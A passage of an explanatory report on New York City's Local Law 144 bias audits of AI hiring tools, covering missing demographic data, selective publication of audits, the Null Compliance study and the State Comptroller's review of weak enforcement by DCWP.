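Suppose an audit covers 100 men and 100 women, and the tool advanced 50 of the men and 45 of the women. Another 40 applicants did not state their sex. The men's rate stays at 50% throughout the table.

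| Assumption about the 40 | Women advanced | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out, as the audit does | 45 of 100 | 0.90 |
| All are women, and none advanced | 45 of 140 | 0.64 |
| All are women, and all advanced | 85 of 140 | 1.21 |
| Half are women, and none of those advanced | 45 of 120 | 0.75 |
| Half are women, and 45% of those advanced | 54 of 120 | 0.90 |

The published ratio of 0.90 could therefore be as low as 0.64 or as high as 1.21. Gerchick and colleagues calculated the same kind of range for the real audits that disclosed their missing data, and 70% of the ratios had a lower limit below 0.8.

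That figure rests on the very extreme assumption that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group, the tool rejected every one of them, and the comparison group's rate stayed the same. Only one group in each table can contain all the missing people, so the cases that make up the 70% cannot all occur at once. The researchers accept that the assumption is unlikely to hold and call their limits demonstrative. When they instead divided the missing people among the groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the share fell to 28%. Even this assumes the worst outcome for each group's missing members. In the example, if half of the 40 were men and the tool rejected all 40, both sexes' rates would fall and the ratio would return to 0.90.

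The Eightfold audit leaves out most candidate records. Sex is missing for 74,997,062 of them, about 76%, and race for 85,587,944, about 85%. The known and unknown records add up to 98.8 million in the table for sex and 101.0 million in the table for race, and Eightfold does not explain the difference. With so much missing, the formula gives men a range from about 0.15 to 1.5, which is too wide to be of much use.

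The missing records could change the result if the men in them scored worse than the known men. Suppose men make up the same share of the unknown records as of the known ones, and the unknown women score like the known women. The men's ratio would then fall to 0.8 if 47% of the unknown men met the bar, compared with 60.5% of the known men. That gap is large but not implausible. People who skip the question about sex may differ from those who answer it, and some employers may not ask, so the missing records may come disproportionately from certain industries. But the missing men would have to do worse while the missing women did not, and there is no obvious reason why that would happen.

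An auditor can partly check for a disparity hidden by missing demographic data, because the tool also scored the applicants who did not state their race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors publish the rate for these applicants. If it is close to everyone else's, a large hidden disparity would require the undisclosed members of one group to do much worse than its known members, and those of another group to do much better than theirs.

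Race data is also missing outside New York's audits. About 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics data have no recorded race. Bommasani and colleagues expect that this made them undercount adverse impact, partly because they had to skip positions with too few applicants whose race was known.

### Reports posted since November 2024

Newer reports share many features with the 116 audits, but they are not a systematic sample, so they cannot show whether ratios have risen or fallen.

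Workday's *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight* (2026) analyzes Spotlight, one of the features that the *Mobley* plaintiffs challenge. It covers Workday's own applicants for jobs in the New York area over the six months to February 2026, and finds "no evidence of disparate impact". The data is recent and local, as Galdon Clavell and González Sendino had recommended. But the analysis includes only the five job profiles with the most applications, and leaves out anyone who did not state their race or sex. Workday cautions that outcomes may differ for other employers. Workday has also kept its bias tests of Candidate Skills Match privileged in *Mobley*, so outsiders can read only the analysis that it chose to publish, though nothing suggests that the privileged tests went badly.

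Plum, whose assessment Bloomberg's 2023 audit covered, went further than the law requires. Its main report from November 2025 found no group below 0.8 by race or sex. An addendum by Plum (2025) adds age and disability:

| | Applications | Selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 68,050 | 36,397 | 1.00 |
| 40 or older | 8,251 | 4,297 | 0.97 |
| Not disabled | 72,875 | 39,021 | 1.00 |
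| Disabled | 1,936 | 939 | 0.91 |

These figures show that a vendor can test for age disparities, which the New York audit omits and the *Mobley* plaintiffs' expert did not analyse. The figures are incomplete because Plum did not know the applicant's age for 480,764 applications, 86% of the total. The gap for disabled applicants is more than four standard errors, but readers can infer little about any one disability from a ratio for the whole group.

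Several companies publish an audit without saying that the law covers their tool. PwC's *Independent bias audit* (2026) reserves the right to argue that the law does not cover its tool. Conductor AI's *AEDT Bias Audit* examines Fit Score, a tool that had rated 3,064,538 candidates, and says that the auditor treated it as an AEDT only for the analysis. An employer that takes this position can presumably stop publishing if the results get worse.

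### Fair tools, selective publication or a weak measure

Most published ratios are above 0.8. This may be partly because most of the tools treat groups fairly. Vendors can adjust a model during training to achieve this, and they have a reason to because their customers fear lawsuits. It may also be partly because tools with poor results are missing from the sample, and partly because the audit cannot detect the disparities that matter.

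Selective publication is plausible because employers can avoid publishing in several ways. Fleischer-Black reports that some clients of the auditor Paul White shelved their audits after the city narrowed its definition of an AEDT, and that companies worry about litigators exploiting published results. But 53% of the published audits contain a low ratio, so employers do not hide every unwelcome figure. They may publish audits with low ratios for tiny groups and withhold those with low ratios for large groups, which a count of audits would not reveal.

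The best evidence would be the audits that employers commissioned but never posted, which a city or a court could request from the auditors. If their ratios were similar to the published ones, selective publication would not explain much. Gerchick and colleagues' dataset already allows a weaker test. They found 25 reports from 2023 but a 2024 successor for only 13. If the 12 without a successor had lower ratios in 2023 than the other 13, that would suggest that employers stop publishing after poor results. The test would be imperfect, since some of those employers may have stopped using the tool or posted a new report that the researchers missed.

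Testing whether the measure is too weak would require recalculating the results from the same records, separately for each job and at the cut-off the employer actually used. Bommasani and colleagues recalculated pymetrics' results by job, though not at the employers' actual cut-offs, and found adverse impact in individual positions that the pooled ratios had hidden. This is good evidence that a clean audit can miss real disparities, at least for pymetrics between 2018 and 2022. Most positions showed no detectable adverse impact, which gives some support to the first explanation, but disparities can also go undetected in positions with few applicants.

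The same calculation for Eightfold, HireVue and Workday would need applicants' scores, job titles, race and sex, and each employer's cut-off. Employers and vendors hold most of this data between them, but Local Law 144 does not require them to combine it.

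## Missing audits and weak enforcement in New York

New York City has thousands of employers, but Gerchick and colleagues found audits from only 31 organisations in the first sixteen months of enforcement. Either few employers use a screening tool that Local Law 144 covers, or many use one and have not posted an audit. DCWP could ask employers which is true, but it has mostly waited for applicants to complain.

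### A search of 391 employers

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues tested what a job seeker could find. In October and November 2023, after an hour's training, 155 Cornell University students searched employers' websites and their profiles on LinkedIn and Indeed. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking for an audit report and the notice that employers must give applicants. They did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices sent only to applicants.

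| | Employers | Posted an audit report | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both. In the paper, 13 is also the number of different audit reports, because some of the 18 employers with audits had posted the same report as their vendor.

Even the 5% rate for audit reports may be too high for employers in general. The researchers drew the 391 employers at random from a list of 511, to which they had added 14 employers whose reports they found in a pilot study. If all 14 stayed on the list, the draw would have included about 11 of them, leaving about seven reports among the other 380 employers. The rest of the list consisted mostly of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the study provides little evidence about shops, warehouses or restaurants.

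Of the 386 impact ratios in the 13 documents, nine (2.3%) are below 0.8. Nearly 98% are at or above that threshold, although the text of *Null Compliance* gives 96%. At a rate of 2.3%, about four in ten audits with 23 ratios would contain at least one below 0.8 if low ratios were randomly distributed. The 53% that Gerchick and colleagues found in their larger collection is therefore further from the earlier result than the 96% suggests.

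### Null compliance

The researchers could count the employers that had complied with the law, but not those that had broken it. Whether the law covers a tool depends partly on how much weight the employer gives its output, which outsiders cannot see. An outsider who finds no report therefore cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or uses a tool the law doesn't cover. The researchers call this problem "null compliance." They list seven possible reasons for finding no report, which have different legal consequences.

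| Why an outsider finds nothing | Has the employer broken Local Law 144? |
|---|---|
| It uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one but does not know about the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It accepts that the law applies but is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but has chosen not to post it | Yes, if it is using the tool |
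| It notifies applicants by email or post | Not by doing so, but it must still post the audit summary |
| It has posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Perhaps, since the audit summary must be conspicuous |

Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, also emailed the employers at the researchers' request. Of the 26 that completed its survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. All 23 may be right, but nobody outside those companies can check whether the law applies.

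Some employers may have posted nothing because the law led them to avoid AI hiring tools. One told the researchers that it uses such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Michael Schulman, a lawyer at Morrison & Foerster, told Columbia News Service that he had heard of employers giving up AI in hiring because of the law. This may not help applicants. Schulman's clients worried that investment banks and private equity firms would go back to hiring through alumni networks and word of mouth, which no one has to audit.

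*Null Compliance* recommends that the law cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer uses it. That would settle the third case in the table but not the first, because outsiders still could not tell whether an employer uses any tool unless employers had to declare it.

### The cost of posting a bad result

An employer whose audit shows a low ratio can withhold it, or post it and comply with the city's law but give potential plaintiffs evidence. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine for a year without complying at $547,500, or $1,500 a day, and notes that a discrimination case can cost much more. Missing notices count separately and could bring up to $15 million in fines for 10,000 applicants. The potential fines are large enough to matter, but the city rarely detects violations.

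Suppose an employer thinks it has a 1 in 100 chance of paying the full $547,500 in fines, and that posting a ratio of 0.7 would raise its chance of losing a $5 million lawsuit by one percentage point. On average, not posting would cost it about $5,500 and posting would cost it $50,000. With these invented figures, posting would be cheaper only if the chance of the fine were above about 1 in 11.

The research dates from when the EEOC was still a threat to employers with low ratios. The main threat now comes from private plaintiffs, who can use a posted audit in a new way under New York State's 2025 amendment. An employer that has published a low ratio would struggle to argue that it could not have predicted the next year's disparity.

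Lawmakers could protect employers from having their posted figures used against them in court. This would make posting safer for employers but take evidence away from applicants.

Lawyers also have reason to keep problems private. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) suggests that companies consider having outside counsel conduct a privileged review of their existing audits. This is reasonable advice for a client that wants to fix a defective audit, but privilege may keep the defects from applicants who sue, as it has with Workday's own bias tests.

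### What auditors told researchers

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 17 experts and practitioners between July 2023 and January 2024. Most of the auditors among them liked the spirit of the law but did not think it worked well. One said the definition of a covered tool "creates huge loopholes", and people who knew how the city had drafted the law said vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken it.

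Auditors also had trouble getting data. The employer has to arrange the audit, but the vendor often holds the records, and the law does not require the vendor to hand them over. Non-disclosure agreements in some contracts between vendors and employers blocked access. One auditor called vendors' cooperation "one of the biggest obstacles to clients complying" and described having to be aggressive to get the data. This may be another reason that some employers who want to comply have no audit to post.

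Other clients lacked the data or disliked the results. One had no record of applicants' sex and assumed an even split because the national population is about half female. Some auditors inferred race or sex from names, which the city's rule forbids. Clients with poor results sometimes assumed they had sent the wrong files. One auditor said the rules on choosing data were so loose that a dishonest auditor could easily pick records that gave "stellar results".

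The interviews also provide the most direct evidence that employers have withheld audits. *Null Compliance* reports that, according to several audit firms, clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the audit. Auditors also said that in their experience many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of the four-fifths rule. Withheld audits could explain why so few of the 386 published ratios fall short of it.

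This evidence is limited because the auditors spoke anonymously, the paper does not say how many clients held back their results, and people who sell audits benefit if employers believe that biased tools are common. But few other people have seen both the published and the unpublished audits. The researchers also know of one employer that took down its report, which had shown ratios below 0.8 for two groups, before their search began. The employer did not reply to their questions and may simply have stopped using the tool in New York.

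Groves and colleagues conclude that the law has failed to create an effective auditing regime. They support this partly by saying that only 19 of the city's thousands of employers had posted audits, but five of the 19 reports they found came from vendors and 14 from employers.

### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper, the auditors called the enforcement "ineffective". *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, gives a fuller account. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting Group, which did the HireVue audits described earlier. Both DCI and DLA Piper sell help with complying with the law.

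DCWP relies mainly on complaints, and it received two in those two years, according to a company's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling 311, the city's general information line, 12 times. Operators routed only three of the calls correctly. They sent others to the wrong agencies and told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

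Better routing would solve only part of the problem. Applicants can use DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page to report an employer that used a covered tool without an audit, a posted summary or the required notices. But they have to know that the employer used the tool, which they are supposed to learn from the notice. Applicants therefore have the least information to support a complaint when an employer ignores the whole law.

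DCWP also reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. That figure counts potential violations rather than companies, so it does not show how many of the 32 had one. DCWP might have found more problems if its staff had used the agency's own Enforcement Workbook and consulted the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, but they did neither.

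The choice of companies is a bigger weakness because DCWP took the 32 names from publications by Cornell researchers and the ACLU listing employers that had already posted audits. The review therefore could not find missing audits, and employers that had posted nothing faced less scrutiny than those that had tried to comply.

### The recommendations DCWP refused

The Comptroller made 13 recommendations. DCWP accepted ten in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt. It agreed to write clearer instructions for complaints, train its staff, track each complaint from start to finish, check whether employers renew their audits every year, and get technical help from the Office of Technology and Innovation. It also said it would investigate in more ways, such as through interviews and demonstrations of the tools.

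DCWP would not study why it receives so few complaints or set up a process for finding unreported violations. It also would not agree to investigate every potential violation the Comptroller's staff identified, though it may look at some. It has therefore agreed to improve how it handles the cases it receives, but not to look for the employers that *Null Compliance* could not classify.

The agency's stated reasons were that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. The first is weak because employers that post nothing leave little evidence either way, and DCWP is better placed than anyone to collect some. The second is more reasonable for an agency that also enforces wage rules and licenses businesses. But it could start cheaply by writing to large employers to ask whether they use a screening tool and, if so, why they think the law does not cover it. When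 Cornell researchers tried something similar, they got 26 completed surveys from 387 emails, though a letter from a regulator would probably get more responses.

Sources disagree about whether DCWP can investigate on its own initiative. *Null Compliance* states that the law gives it no such power, while the Comptroller's staff found that the law allows proactive enforcement but that DCWP rarely uses it. According to Timko and Schmidt, DCWP did not claim in its reply to lack the power.

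### Enforcement since the audit

Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who took office in January 2026, appointed Sam Levine, formerly the Federal Trade Commission's head of consumer protection, as DCWP commissioner. According to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026), Levine's work at the commission addressed alleged discrimination by AI. By April, DCWP had sued a food delivery company over couriers' pay, reached a settlement of more than $5 million with other delivery platforms, and won a judgment with more than $2.2 million in penalties against an employment agency that charged job seekers illegal fees.

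None of the actions that Gibson Dunn describes concerns hiring software, and the firm's advice to businesses does not mention Local Law 144. DLA Piper expects stricter enforcement of that law, but neither DLA Piper nor Timko and Schmidt report a fine under it. The agency's recent cases show that it will pursue large penalties when it has a clear violation and identifiable victims. When an audit is missing, the agency has neither until someone establishes that the law covers the tool.

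New rules do not seem close either. DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027*, which covers July 2026 to June 2027, includes nothing on hiring tools. The narrow definition of a covered tool will probably stay as it is, and the agenda contains no plan to replace the race and sex categories that Local Law 144 borrows from the federal EEO-1 form.

The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires the city's technology department to study how algorithmic tools and AEDTs affect city employees, including how the city hires them. The study will not cover private employers, but it could show how a large employer decides which of its tools count as AEDTs. The law took effect in February without the mayor's signature. It sets no deadline for the study, but the department must report to the mayor and the council's speaker within three months of finishing it.
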